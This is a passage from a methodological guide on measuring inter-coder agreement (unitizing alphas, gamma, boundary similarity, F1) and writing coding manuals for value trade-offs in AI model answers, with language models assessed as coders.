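Free software now calculates the coefficients, and some of its settings matter for model answers. According to its manual, *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016), the program assumes that a text ends where the last coded unit ends, unless the user enters the text's full length. Model answers often finish with an offer of further help that nobody codes. In the driving answer, the program would drop sentences 11 and 12, on which the coders agree, and this would lower the overall coefficient from 0.66 to 0.60 and the one for relevance from 0.83 to 0.75. An uncoded sentence at the start would still be counted, because the program always begins at zero.

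The program also does not accept data in which one coder's units overlap. This is awkward for trade-offs, since a coder may want to mark the same sentence as both autonomy and safety. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* reports a tool for texts with several interpretations at once. ATLAS.ti, a widely used program for coding text, instead sorts codes into "semantic domains", as González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement*. A coder may apply only one code from each domain to a passage but may use several domains. If every value is its own domain, a coder can mark a sentence with two values, and the researcher gets a separate alpha for each value, based on whether the coders applied it.

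These alphas, calculated by sentence, are 0.64 for autonomy, 0.57 for safety and 0 for honesty. The zero is weak evidence against the definition of honesty because only one coder used that code, and only once.

ATLAS.ti also calculates cuα, which can mislead in a less obvious way. González-Prieto and colleagues note that alpha ignores any item that only one coder judged, because there is no second judgment to pair it with, and that this causes some strange results. Suppose Coder 2 had been more cautious and left sentences 7 and 10 blank as well as sentence 8. All the disputed sentences would drop out, and cuα would rise from 0.55 to 1, while the coefficient for relevance would fall from 0.83 to 0.53. Because a team could raise its cuα by leaving the hard sentences blank, anyone who reports cuα needs to report agreement on relevance next to it.

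### Matching units before comparing them

Mathet later developed an alternative to the unitizing alphas with Widlöcher and Jean-Philippe Métivier. Their coefficient, gamma, first matches one coder's units with the other's, then measures how far the matched units differ. Mathet (2017), in *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ*, argues that comparing overlaps is the wrong approach when coders are looking for separate things, such as the names in a news story. Suppose two annotators agree about "Barack Hussein Obama II" and disagree about "Obama" later on. Their agreement is 80% if measured by length in words, but 50% if measured by units. Since both expressions refer to the same man, Mathet sees no reason to give the longer one four times the weight.

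Gamma gives every possible match between units a dissimilarity score. One part of the score depends on position and is 0 if the two units begin and end in the same places. One common version adds the distance between the two beginnings to the distance between the two ends, divides by the combined length of the units, and squares the result. The other part depends on the codes, and in the simplest case is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. An unmatched unit scores 1. A program then searches for the set of matches with the lowest average score, which Mathet calls the disorder.

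For the driving answer, the best set is easy to find by hand:

| Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| autonomy 2–3 | autonomy 2–3 | 0 |
| safety 4 | safety 4 | 0 |
| autonomy 6–8 | autonomy 6 | 0.25 |
| no partner | safety 7 | 1 |
| safety 9 | safety 9–10 | 0.11 |
| honesty 10 | no partner | 1 |

The third dissimilarity is (2/4)² = 0.25, because the two units begin at the same point, end two sentences apart, and have a combined length of four sentences. The average is 2.36/6, or 0.39.

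To correct for chance, the program shuffles the units many times, finds the best matches for each random version, and averages their disorder. Then

γ = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

If the random versions of this answer had an average disorder of 0.8, a figure made up for illustration, gamma would be 1 − 0.39/0.8 = 0.51.

Gamma allows overlapping units, which is an advantage where a passage serves two values. But a low gamma doesn't show whether the disagreement is over positions or codes, so Mathet added γcat, a direct alternative to cuα that compares only the codes of matched units and gives less weight to pairs whose positions differ a lot.

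Mathet's main criticism of cuα is that it can count a disagreement about position as a disagreement about codes. The cause is the same boundary overlap that Strijbos and colleagues blamed for their low kappas. When Mathet moved units at random without changing their codes, γcat stayed at 1 until the shifts were more than half of the maximum. At 80% of the maximum, γcat was still above 0.9, while cuα had fallen to 0.5. In a small example with three coders, γcat was 0.36 and cuα was 0.08.

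These tests assume that the original units are separate things with a true position, and that coders err only by misplacing them. That is reasonable for names but less so for the driving answer. All four matched pairs in the table have the same code, so γcat is 1, even though the coders reached opposite conclusions about which value prevails. The matching procedure minimizes total disagreement, so it pairs units with the same code whenever it can. It therefore treats the driving assessment as a safety unit that Coder 1 missed, although Coder 1 read that sentence as serving autonomy. Mathet concedes that matching units involves guessing what the coders meant. The guess will often be wrong in an answer where units lie right next to each other and almost every sentence could serve some value. If researchers use gamma on such answers at all, they should read the list of matches as well as the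 score.

It is also hard to say what counts as a good gamma. *From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA* (2024) reports a gamma of 0.81 for three annotators who marked the answers to 50 questions, and takes this as a sign that its guidelines are reliable. But James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, warns that gamma and the measures for boundaries have no standard scale. Their values depend heavily on the task and on how much credit they give for partial matches, so the customary 0.80 for alpha is not a safe benchmark for gamma. James considers these measures more useful for comparisons, for example between two versions of a coding manual tried on the same answers.

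### Counting the edits between two sets of boundaries

If coders only divide a text and someone assigns the codes later, the agreement measure can ignore codes. James names two popular measures of this kind, Pk and WindowDiff. Both slide a window of fixed size along the text and count how often the two coders' versions disagree about the boundaries inside it. Fournier and Inkpen (2012), in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement*, instead counted the edits needed to turn one coder's boundaries into the other's. Adding or deleting a boundary fixes a full miss, and moving one a short distance fixes a near miss. Their measure, S, is 1 minus the ratio of edits to possible boundary positions.

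That raises Carletta's problem again. The boundaries in the driving answer differ by three edits, so S is 1 − 3/11 = 0.73 by sentence and 1 − 3/239 = 0.99 by word. In *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, Fournier (2013) admitted that S values were too high and proposed a replacement, boundary similarity (B). B ignores places where neither coder put a boundary. Each boundary that both coders placed scores 1, each full miss scores 0, each near miss scores something in between, and B is the average of these scores.

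Fournier illustrates the difference with eleven lines of Coleridge's *Kubla Khan*. One coder divides them after line 2, where Kubla Khan's decree ends, and after line 5, where the description of the river ends. The other coder makes a single change.

| The other coder's version | S | B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out one boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Puts one boundary a line too early | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Adds a third boundary | 0.90 | 0.67 |

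S gives these the same score. B ranks the small shift above the extra boundary and the extra boundary above the missing one. That order seems right, although the half mark for a one-line shift is arbitrary, as Fournier acknowledges.

In the driving answer, only Coder 1 placed a boundary after sentence 9, and only Coder 2 placed boundaries after sentences 6 and 7. None of these is next to an unmatched boundary from the other coder, so all three are full misses and B is 6/9, or 0.67. When there are no near misses, B equals the ratio that Carletta suggested for texts with no natural base.

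The choice between S and B can reverse a study's conclusion about whether its coders agree. Fournier corrected each for chance by using it as the measure of raw agreement in a version of Scott's pi. For seven coders who had divided a magazine article by topic, the result was 0.76 with S and 0.44 with B. For five groups of students who had divided chapters of the novel *The Moonstone*, it ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 with S and from 0.18 to 0.40 with B. The lower figures are easier to believe, because some students placed boundaries several times as often as others. Fournier also generated random divisions of the novel, which should agree only slightly. The coefficient for these was also high with S, but low with B.

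A one-sentence difference can matter a great deal in a twelve-sentence answer, so credit for near misses is less suitable there than in a novel, where it hardly matters whether a new topic starts one paragraph earlier. Suppose one coder begins the unit about taking the keys at sentence 9 and the other at sentence 8. B treats this as a near miss, but the choice of boundary determines whether arranging lifts counts as support for the father's independence or as a step towards confiscation. For answers this short, it would be safer to count near misses as full misses, or to report B both ways.

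### Choosing a measure for model answers

The choice of measure depends mainly on who sets the boundaries. If coders divide a sample of answers under fixed rules and someone then settles on one division for the coding, the researcher can report B or kappa for the boundaries, with the base stated, and ordinary alpha for the codes. If coders mark and code their own units, the researcher should report the coefficients for relevance and for shared codes together, and add Uα if the study counts units. The table uses short names for the measures above and gives their values for the driving answer.

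| Question | Measure | Value | Undefined if | Misleading if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the coders mark equally many units? | Guetzkow's index | 0, no disagreement | Neither marks a unit | They mark different units |
| Do they put boundaries in the same places? | Kappa for boundaries | 0.38 by sentence, 0.79 by word | Both mark every possible place, or none | The base includes places nobody would choose |
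| How close are their boundaries? | B | 0.67 | Neither places a boundary | A shift of one sentence changes the meaning |
| Do they agree on which text is relevant? | Alpha for relevance | 0.83 | There are no gaps, or only gaps | Someone takes it as agreement on codes |
| Does the text carry the same labels? | uα | 0.66 | One label covers everything | One coder splits units that the other keeps whole |
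| Do the codes match where both coded? | cuα | 0.55 | The shared text has only one code, or there is none | A coder leaves doubtful text blank |
| Do whole units and their codes match? | Uα | 0.41 | There are fewer than two units in all | Agreement on gaps matters to the study |
| Do the units correspond, allowing for shifts? | Gamma | Disorder of 0.39 before correction for chance | There are no units | Someone applies the thresholds for alpha |
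| Do corresponding units have the same code? | γcat | 1 | No units match up, or all have one code | Units are so close together that the wrong ones match |

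## What a coding manual for competing values has to say

A coefficient shows how far two coders disagree about the driving assessment in sentence 7, but they need a rule in the coding manual to decide how to code it. Such rules are harder to write for values than for topics, because an answer can name a value without supporting it, support it without naming it, or praise it and then recommend something else.

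### The parts of an entry

A manual has an entry for each code and some rules that apply to all of them. The online lesson *codebook and team coding* gives each entry a name, a definition, a typical example, and rules for when to apply the code and when not to. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, added notes that distinguish each code from the ones coders are most likely to confuse with it. They asked students at Boston University how they used AI in their coursework. One code covers students who get an answer from the AI and then solve the problem themselves to check it, and another covers students who solve the problem first and then have the AI check their work. Coders need a note pointing out that these codes differ only in the order of the steps.

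A definition should state one general principle. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) instructed a model to name value codes in three to eight everyday words, keep distinct considerations apart, and avoid tying the name to the situations in the examples. "Respecting people's choices about their own lives" would meet these conditions, but "respecting a father's wish to drive" would be too specific.

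A definition of autonomy also has to specify whose autonomy it means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded 1,500 people's descriptions of how AI should behave. In their codebook, "autonomy" meant that the AI operates without human control. Only four responses mentioned it, and three of those rejected it. Many respondents wanted the AI to leave decisions to people, but those wishes counted as objections to a different code, "influential", along with complaints about bias. Anyone who took "autonomy" to mean the user's autonomy would therefore wrongly conclude that hardly anyone cared about it.

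A coding manual's examples should include both clear and borderline cases, and they need checking. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale gave a language model a prompt with a sample response from someone who wants AI to make life easier for everyone and tell the truth. The sample coding quotes this person as not wanting AI to be ambitious or too smart, but that isn't in the response. Elsewhere, the prompt forbids coding anything without explicit evidence. The model assigned codes more freely than the human annotator, though nobody tested whether this example contributed.

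Coders use an order of precedence to choose between two entries that fit the same passage. Geng and colleagues needed one to code students' views of how AI affected their learning. They coded a response as positive if it gave a positive overall verdict, such as "mostly positive", even if it also listed drawbacks, which had separate codes. They coded it as "mixed" if the student weighed both sides without reaching a verdict. The same rule would suit model answers that weigh autonomy against safety and then favor one, since coders could otherwise call almost any balanced answer mixed.

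Manuals differ on whether a passage may have several codes. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had two people read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and choose its single most prominent value. They agreed on 62.4% of the texts (kappa 0.58). The paper points to close boundaries between values, which allow plausible second readings. If so, the problem was spread across the texts rather than concentrated in a few hard ones. Individual annotators departed from the reference label, on which two models had agreed, 22% of the time. Both departed from it on 5% of the texts, which is what chance would give if all the texts were equally difficult (0.22 × 0.22). Most of the texts may have had a plausible second value, or the annotators may have made random slips, and a forced choice can't distinguish between these explanations.

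The guidelines for the data in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) let annotators mark several values in one sentence. This suits trade-offs better than a one-value limit, which would force coders to resolve the trade-off themselves. The manual can require each code to pass its own test so that coders don't add values freely.

A blank can mean several things, so the manual has to separate them. In *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present themselves in different relationships, a model rates each value from 1, for its opposite, to 5, for strong expression, and enters −1 if the conversation contains no evidence. Without the −1, a conversation that never mentions safety could appear to oppose it. Annotators for *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) had to write that none of the values was present, which distinguishes a considered "none" from a skipped item. For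 model answers, the manual should distinguish a blank from an "uncodable" segment, in which the coder can't tell whether a value is involved, for example because a table has lost its headings. Geng and colleagues did not let coders combine "uncodable" with any other code, which prevents coders from using it to hedge.

### Mentioned, endorsed, acted on or overridden

A count of values doesn't show how an answer treats them. In the responses that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded, "influential" was the seventh most mentioned of about fifty values, but 265 of its 282 mentions were objections. A study of trade-offs needs to distinguish at least four ways an answer can treat a value.

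| Treatment | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | The segment refers to the value, but not as a reason for or against anything | "Leaflets on this topic often discuss independence" |
| Endorsed | The segment presents the value as important or as a reason | Sentence 2, on the father's right to a say |
| Acted on | The segment recommends a step that serves the value | Sentence 6, on asking how he feels |
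| Overridden | The segment recommends a step that sacrifices the value for another | Sentence 9, on taking the keys |

*VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of how consistent models' values are, separates mention from endorsement with the rule that saying something exists does not show support for it. The rule is hard to apply to sentence 3, which states the fact that driving keeps the father independent, because in a discussion of whether to take his keys that fact is a reason to hesitate. The test in the table therefore depends on how a statement is used in the discussion. It treats the crash warning in sentence 4 the same way, since counting warnings as endorsements but not facts about independence would bias the coding towards safety.

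*VAL-Bench* also counts a value as supported if any part of a response supports it, even if the response gives another value priority. That works for listing the values in an answer but not for finding which one takes priority, since two answers can support the same values and still give opposite advice.

Endorsement and action need separate codes because an answer can praise the father's right to decide and then recommend only steps that don't involve him. A step also often serves a value without naming it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), the model that labels responses must count values that appear in their intent, actions or attitudes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's prompt forbids inferring values in this way. Their rule makes sense for a survey in which people state their wishes, but in the driving answer it could leave sentences 6 to 8, most of the practical advice, without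 codes. A manual can allow inferred values and have coders record whether the text names them.

Some existing labels come close to "overridden". Under the guidelines in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), a sentence that violates a value still expresses it, and annotators mark its stance as negative. Under those for *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, annotators decide whether a value is attained or constrained. Sentence 9 would count as negative autonomy in the first scheme and constrained autonomy in the second, but neither label identifies the value that prevailed. A researcher couldn't tell an answer that puts safety above the father's wishes from one that puts the family's convenience above them. "Negative" is also misleading for an answer that overrides a value with evident regret.

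Conditions need a separate column, like the one for sentence 9 in the earlier discussion of context. One survey respondent wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's scale has codes for positive, mixed and negative mentions, but none fits, because the respondent's view is firm but depends on the request. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise binary comparisons for losing such conditions, but their own scale loses them too. Their code for customisation captures some. Coders should copy out the condition itself, since a label such as "conditional" would not distinguish a last resort from a formality.

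### Two specimen entries

Here is how the entries for "autonomy" and "safety overrides autonomy" might look. Nobody has tested them on real coders.

| Part | Autonomy | Safety overrides autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | People's control over decisions about their own lives, including the practical means to carry them out | Protecting someone from harm by going against the choice of the person whom the step affects |
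| Apply when | The segment treats a person's wishes or independence as a reason, or recommends a step that gives them a choice, information for a choice still open to them, or the means to act on one | The segment recommends such a step, and the answer shows that the person objects or has chosen otherwise |
| Do not apply when | The independence is the AI's own, or the step only adds comfort | The segment only warns of a danger, or covers what to do after the override |
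| Clear example | "Ask him how he feels about driving" | "If he fails and keeps driving, take the keys" |
| Borderline example | "Line up lifts and deliveries": apply, because they replace the car | "He refuses to stop, so hide the keys until he has seen a doctor": apply, with the time limit as a condition |
| Precedence | A purpose stated in the answer outranks one that the coder infers | Use this code in place of separate codes for the two values |
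| Several codes | Add any other value whose own test the segment passes | Add only values outside this conflict, such as honesty |
| Doubtful cases | Mark the code "open" if the text supports two readings, and "uncodable" if essential text is missing | The same |

Suppose also that the safety entry covers warnings of harm and any step that reduces a risk mentioned in the answer. The two coders then return to the sentences they disagreed on.

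| Sentence | Coder 1 had | Coder 2 had | Under the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Arrange a driving assessment | autonomy | safety | Safety, with autonomy open |
| 8. Line up lifts and deliveries | autonomy | gap | Autonomy |
| 10. Tell him that you did it, and why | honesty | safety | Honesty |

Sentence 10 is the easiest. It gets the honesty code because neither safety nor autonomy applies. Coder 2 had chosen safety because telling the father is the last step in taking his keys, but the override entry excludes what happens afterwards. Autonomy doesn't apply because the user has already made the decision and the answer doesn't suggest that the father could challenge it.

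Sentence 8 is coded "autonomy" because the definition includes practical means. Both coders had already given sentence 3 that code because driving keeps the father independent, so withholding it from the arrangements that replace driving would be inconsistent. But a narrower definition, limited to having a say, would be just as consistent and would exclude both sentences.

The entries only partly settle how to code sentence 7. Both coders must code safety, because the assessment reduces the risk of a crash. They can also rule out an override, because nothing shows that the father objects to being tested. Whether the assessment serves his autonomy depends on how he comes to take it. It protects his control over the decision if he agrees to it and can keep driving if he passes, but it mainly gathers evidence against him if the user books it behind his back. The sentence fits both situations,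 so Coder 1 may keep autonomy as a second code and Coder 2 may leave it out, provided both mark the autonomy code as open. A rule that every assessment serves autonomy would make the coders agree but hide the ambiguity in the answer.

Coder 1 now counts five sentences that endorse or act on autonomy and three that endorse or act on safety, while Coder 2 counts four and three. Both coders have autonomy ahead, but only because the definition is broad. Under the narrow definition, Coder 1 would have three sentences for each value, and Coder 2 would have three for safety and two for autonomy. Sentence 9 has the same code under both definitions. It is the only sentence that ranks the two values, and the coders agree that it has safety overriding autonomy on a condition. For a study of prevailing values, that code is more useful than the totals.

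### Revising the manual and testing it on fresh text

The entries also raise agreement on this answer. Alpha by sentence goes from 0.64 to 0.83 for autonomy, from 0.57 to 1 for safety and from 0 to 1 for honesty. This isn't evidence that the entries are reliable, because their purpose was to settle how to code these sentences. A manual that only listed the correct codes for the twelve sentences would give an alpha of 1 for every value but be useless for any other answer.

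Pilot coding is the best way to find out what a manual lacks. *Achieving Reliability* recommends starting with a table of which codes the coders confuse, since disagreements often cluster in a few pairs, and then reading the passages behind each cluster. If a certain phrase keeps confusing coders, the researcher adds a rule and an example for it. If one segment contains several things to code, the researcher uses smaller units. If the scheme combines two questions, the researcher separates them. In the chapter's example of this last problem, a coder finds a brown chick when the only codes are "yellow chick" and "brown goat". A value code also combines two questions if some coders apply it whenever a sentence mentions the value and others only when the sentence recommends it.

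Geng and colleagues tried their codebooks on five responses per question and then on 25. They treated repeated use of "other" by several coders as a sign of a missing category. One added code covered students who enter a problem and accept the AI's answer as it stands.

Each revised version of the manual needs to be tested on new passages. Coders who see the same passages again may remember the codes agreed in discussion and stop consulting the manual. A language model that starts fresh with each passage won't remember those codes, but rules fitted to old passages can still fail on new ones. *Achieving Reliability* also calls for a new coder in the final test, and for training that adds nothing to the written scheme. People who have revised a manual together share an understanding that they may never have written down.

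According to the chapter, revision should take two to four rounds, and the final test should cover at least 10% of the data. With 1,000 answers, a researcher might therefore reserve 200 at the start, half for the revisions and half for the final test. *Guidelines for Establishing Reliability When Coding Narrative Data* (2015) treats reliability as an evolving process as well as an end product. That describes the revisions well, but readers still need a reliability figure from text that wasn't used in them.

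### Two codebooks from 2026

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale adapted ValueCompass, a codebook based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. One researcher first read all the responses and labelled 400 of them without a fixed list of codes. The team then added codes for simulating a human and for seeking a relationship with the user, and changed three others. Two people independently coded a 10% sample, and their average kappa, weighted across the codes, was 0.49. The same average was 0.55 between the first annotator and the language model on that sample, but this may overstate their agreement because the annotator had seen the model's results before she coded the sample.

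The two people had stable but different readings of certain codes, including "helpful, friendship and love". In the paper's descriptions, that code includes some people who simply wanted AI to be helpful, but "helpful" is also a typical request under "utility", which may explain the difference. A note distinguishing the two codes might have prevented many of these disagreements. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend that annotators develop the codebook together and discuss their differences.

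Geng and colleagues' entries did have such notes. The team used three language models from different companies as coders, giving each the codebook and 756 responses but not the others' codes. They accepted the 445 responses (58.9%) on which all three sets of codes matched exactly. A fourth model resolved the rest by applying the codebook rather than by majority vote.

An exact match is a strict test when a response can have several codes. All three sets of codes matched for 82% of the responses to a question that averaged 1.2 codes per response, but for as few as 38% on one that averaged 2.6. The median kappa for individual codes, excluding rare ones, was 0.88. A manual that records several values, how they are treated and any conditions will therefore produce few exact matches, even between coders who agree on most points.

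These figures come from the same responses the team had read in full to draft the codebooks, so they don't show how the codebooks would perform on new ones. No one coded a sample by hand for comparison either, so the matches are evidence of reliability but not of validity.

### Whether strict rules discard meaning

Some qualitative researchers reject this approach entirely. According to *Achieving Reliability*, they see the researcher as the measuring instrument and believe outsiders can't reproduce a reading that depends on long immersion in the material. In their view, strict rules produce agreement by restricting coders to whatever is easy to agree on.

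*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives this objection some support. The researchers had a model label whether answers explicitly endorsed a user's actions, implicitly endorsed them, explicitly declined to endorse them, or were neutral. Compared with human annotations, the explicit labels were highly reliable, but the distinction between implicit and neutral was not, so the main results exclude implicit and neutral answers. Suppose a model explicitly endorses 20 actions, explicitly declines to endorse 20, and implicitly endorses 60. Its endorsement rate would be 50%, although it endorsed 80 of the 100. The paper reports how many answers it excluded for each model, so readers can at least see how much is missing.

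*TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of models in mental health, keeps all the categories but assigns ambiguous cases to "implicit" or "neutral", which leaves fewer doubtful cases in the explicit codes and more in those two. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) merges weak and strong expressions of a value, partly because the presence of a value may be a more reliable signal than its strength.

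But rules can also preserve distinctions without reducing agreement. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people coded 240 model-written texts and reached a kappa of 0.81 on whether a value was present. Kappa was still 0.81 when the comparison also included the text's stance towards the value. In the specimen entries, the second code, the condition and the "open" mark each preserve information that a single label would lose.

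Written rules are themselves interpretations. Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, refined their definitions by asking a model to justify codes they disagreed with. They describe rewriting definitions for a machine as a second layer of interpretive work. Writing an interpretation down lets others dispute it. A reader of the specimen entry can see that autonomy includes practical independence and can redo the count without it, whereas an expert who coded sentence 8 as autonomy by intuition would have made the same choice without showing it.

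The objection is therefore strong against dropping difficult categories or forcing a single code, but much weaker against written rules in general. Some judgments will still depend on knowledge that a second coder can't have. For those, *Achieving Reliability* suggests listing every case that the researcher placed in the category or, as a last resort, describing the category as well as possible and giving up on high agreement. The driving assessment needs a milder solution. A study could report the autonomy count as four or five sentences and print sentence 7 beside it, so that readers can judge that sentence themselves.

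## Language models as coders: labels and boundaries

A researcher can give a language model a coding manual and ask it either to label units that someone has already marked or to find the units itself. Models are much better at labelling than at finding units, so a high alpha on ready-made sentences is poor evidence that a model can find units itself.

### Giving codes to ready-made units

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared people and models on 14 coding tasks from political science. Each task had 100 texts and one yes-or-no code, such as whether a text discusses taxes or uses moral rhetoric. The three authors, all doctoral students, and 13 models labelled every text using the same written instructions. Another 165 people, recruited online, labelled 20 texts each. The students did not train together or discuss hard cases, because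 the models would not have had access to their decisions.

| Average alpha | Seven clearer tasks | Seven harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Between the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between the students and each of 12 models | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |

Mistral 7B, the thirteenth and oldest model, did worse. The online workers also agreed with the students less than the 12 models did.

Nakamura and colleagues call people and recent models "observationally equivalent", but the people in their comparison were students whose average alpha was below the customary minimum of 0.667 even on the clearer tasks. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have done better. The result therefore supports using a model in place of a careful but untrained reader. *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of how texts describe car features, reports a kappa of 0.68 between the model and people and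 0.64 between people, and claims only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator.

Coding for values is probably among the harder tasks. The students' alpha was 0.75 for taxes, but 0.46 for moral rhetoric and about zero for emotive rhetoric.

The models also tended to disagree with a student on texts that the other students disagreed about. On the clearer tasks, the models' average agreement with one student was about 0.89 when the other two students agreed with each other, and 0.66 when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions, although texts that are merely difficult would produce the same pattern. Their best evidence for ambiguity is that the students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after one codebook was given clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the new version. Everyone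 recoded the same texts, so the students may have remembered some of them, but the models could not have. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

Agreement can be much higher when the material has clearer answers. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 configurations of 20 models on 150 invented interviews with refugees. Each model had to choose the speaker's main unmet need from nine categories, such as food or physical safety. Two experienced coders did the same task and agreed with an alpha of 0.94, and a third researcher settled their disagreements. Against the resulting human codes, the configurations' alphas ranged from 0.17 to 0.92, and 32 of the 46 reached 0.80 or more.

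The results depended on the model's settings as well as on which model was used. When the researchers turned on reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.61 to 0.82 and GPT-5.4 mini went from 0.67 to 0.88. A study that names its model but not the settings therefore leaves out important information.

These figures are probably too optimistic for value trade-offs, because the researchers generated each interview from a plan that specified the main need, whereas nobody planned which value should come first in the driving answer. Marston and colleagues also had the human coders rate how important the other needs were in each interview. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right main need 87.4% of the time, a different need that the coders considered important 11.9% of the time, and something irrelevant less than 1% of the time. It nearly always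 found an important need but sometimes ranked the needs wrongly, which is a problem for a study of prevailing values because the ranking is the result.

Models may also make more mistakes on longer texts. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score 60 interview transcripts from mathematics teachers on four themes, using eight versions of their Smart Coder procedure. In all eight, the transcripts that the model scored correctly on every theme were shorter on average than the rest, by 41 to 92 tokens (words or parts of words). But the eight results are not independent, because all the versions used the same 60 transcripts, and the team did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

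The transcripts averaged fewer than 200 tokens, so the model probably didn't lose track of the text in the middle. Longer transcripts may contain more evidence to weigh, while many short ones are easy to score as zero. For one theme, how two quantities change together, the correctly scored transcripts were sometimes the longer ones. Refining the instructions made a clearer difference, raising kappa from 0.36 to 0.60 when the model reasoned step by step.

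### Finding the passages

When a model has to find the passages itself, researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If each match pairs one unit from each coder, F1 is the same as Holsti's formula and likewise does not correct for chance agreement. It also ignores text that neither coder marked.

In the driving answer, Coder 1 coded eight sentences and Coder 2 coded seven. All seven of Coder 2's sentences are among Coder 1's, so F1 is 14/15, or 0.93, ignoring labels. The coders gave the same label to only five of these, so F1 falls to 10/15, or 0.67, when labels must match. The gap between the two scores measures how much of the disagreement is about labels.

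*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for six models on three tasks: marking mistakes in short texts written from data (such as weather forecasts), errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The table gives the range across the six models when compared with human annotations, and includes gamma, which matches units before comparing them.

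| Task | Categories | F1, labels ignored | F1, labels must match | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in texts written from data | 6 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.18–0.33 | 0.11–0.27 |
| Translation errors | 2 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.01–0.13 |
| Propaganda techniques | 18 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.07–0.20 |

On the first task, the best models roughly matched the agreement between pairs of crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. On propaganda, they fell well short of the expert annotators, who agreed with each other at a gamma of 0.31.

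The models also differed a great deal in how much they marked. The experts marked about 14 passages per news article, while GPT-4o marked two and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking marked 18. Llama 3.3 marked passages more than twice as long as the experts'. These differences would affect a researcher's counts of passages for each value.

A low F1 does not prove that the model is wrong. Kasner and colleagues checked 216 of the models' annotations without knowing which model had made them, and judged about half to be correct. They judged 45% of the 108 crowd workers' annotations they checked on the first task to be correct. Even when labels were ignored, the models' correct annotations overlapped with the human ones by only 51%, so people had apparently missed many real problems. But Kasner and colleagues checked only passages that a person or model had marked, so they could not have found problems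 that both had missed.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) also found a gap when they compared four models with professional annotators in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. On a 2025 dataset covering 14 language pairs, the F1 for overlapping passages, counting even one shared character as an overlap, was 0.45 between two rounds of human annotation and 0.30 to 0.31 between models and people. When the researchers measured how much text the passages shared, the human score barely changed, at 0.43, but the models' scores fell to 0.16 to 0.18. The models were worse at finding translation errors and much worse at marking how far they extended. On an older dataset, the gap in overlap was smaller, with an F1 of 0.51 between people and 0.39 to 0.44 between models and people.

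These scores may understate what current models can do, since Almaghout and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to low for the three models whose settings they controlled. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55 against professional translators, while three other models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. The studies used different texts and different rules for what counts as a match, so their scores are not comparable. Thellmann and colleagues also had only one translator per language, so they could not measure agreement between translators to compare with the 0.55.

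Part of the trouble is technical. Almaghout and colleagues asked the models to quote each passage and give its position, but at least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted words. The researchers had to search the text for each quotation and take the first match, which could be the wrong one if a phrase occurs twice. The method described earlier avoids this problem because a program numbers small pieces of text and the model returns only the numbers.

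### How far error marking resembles value coding

Marking errors and marking values both require a coder to decide what counts, where it begins and ends, and which of several related categories it belongs to. The gap between people and models also appears in tasks other than marking errors. *Universal NER v2* (2026) had models mark names in many languages, and the best one reached an average F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.74 between people. The researchers deliberately gave the models the guidelines written for people, without adapting them.

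Value coding differs from marking translation errors in important ways, however. In the translation data used by Kasner and colleagues, human annotators found no errors in two thirds of the texts, and the passages they marked averaged about 15 characters. In the driving answer, most sentences serve some value and the natural unit is a sentence or a clause, so relevant passages are easier to find and a few extra words at either end matter less. But a value coder has only the answer and the manual, with no original to check against as there is in translation.

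The propaganda task is probably the closest of these to value coding, since it also depends on a passage's rhetorical function and has no original to check against. It had the lowest F1 scores, and even the best model's score fell by more than half when the labels had to match. Results should be better if a fixed set of rules first divides model answers into sentences and clauses, but none of these studies tested this.

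Marking passages is also poorly suited to omissions, as Kasner and colleagues point out. If an answer told the user to take the keys and never mentioned the father's wishes, a coder would have no passage to mark for autonomy, although the omission may be the most important thing about the answer. The coder has to record the omission for the answer as a whole.

### What agreement among models shows

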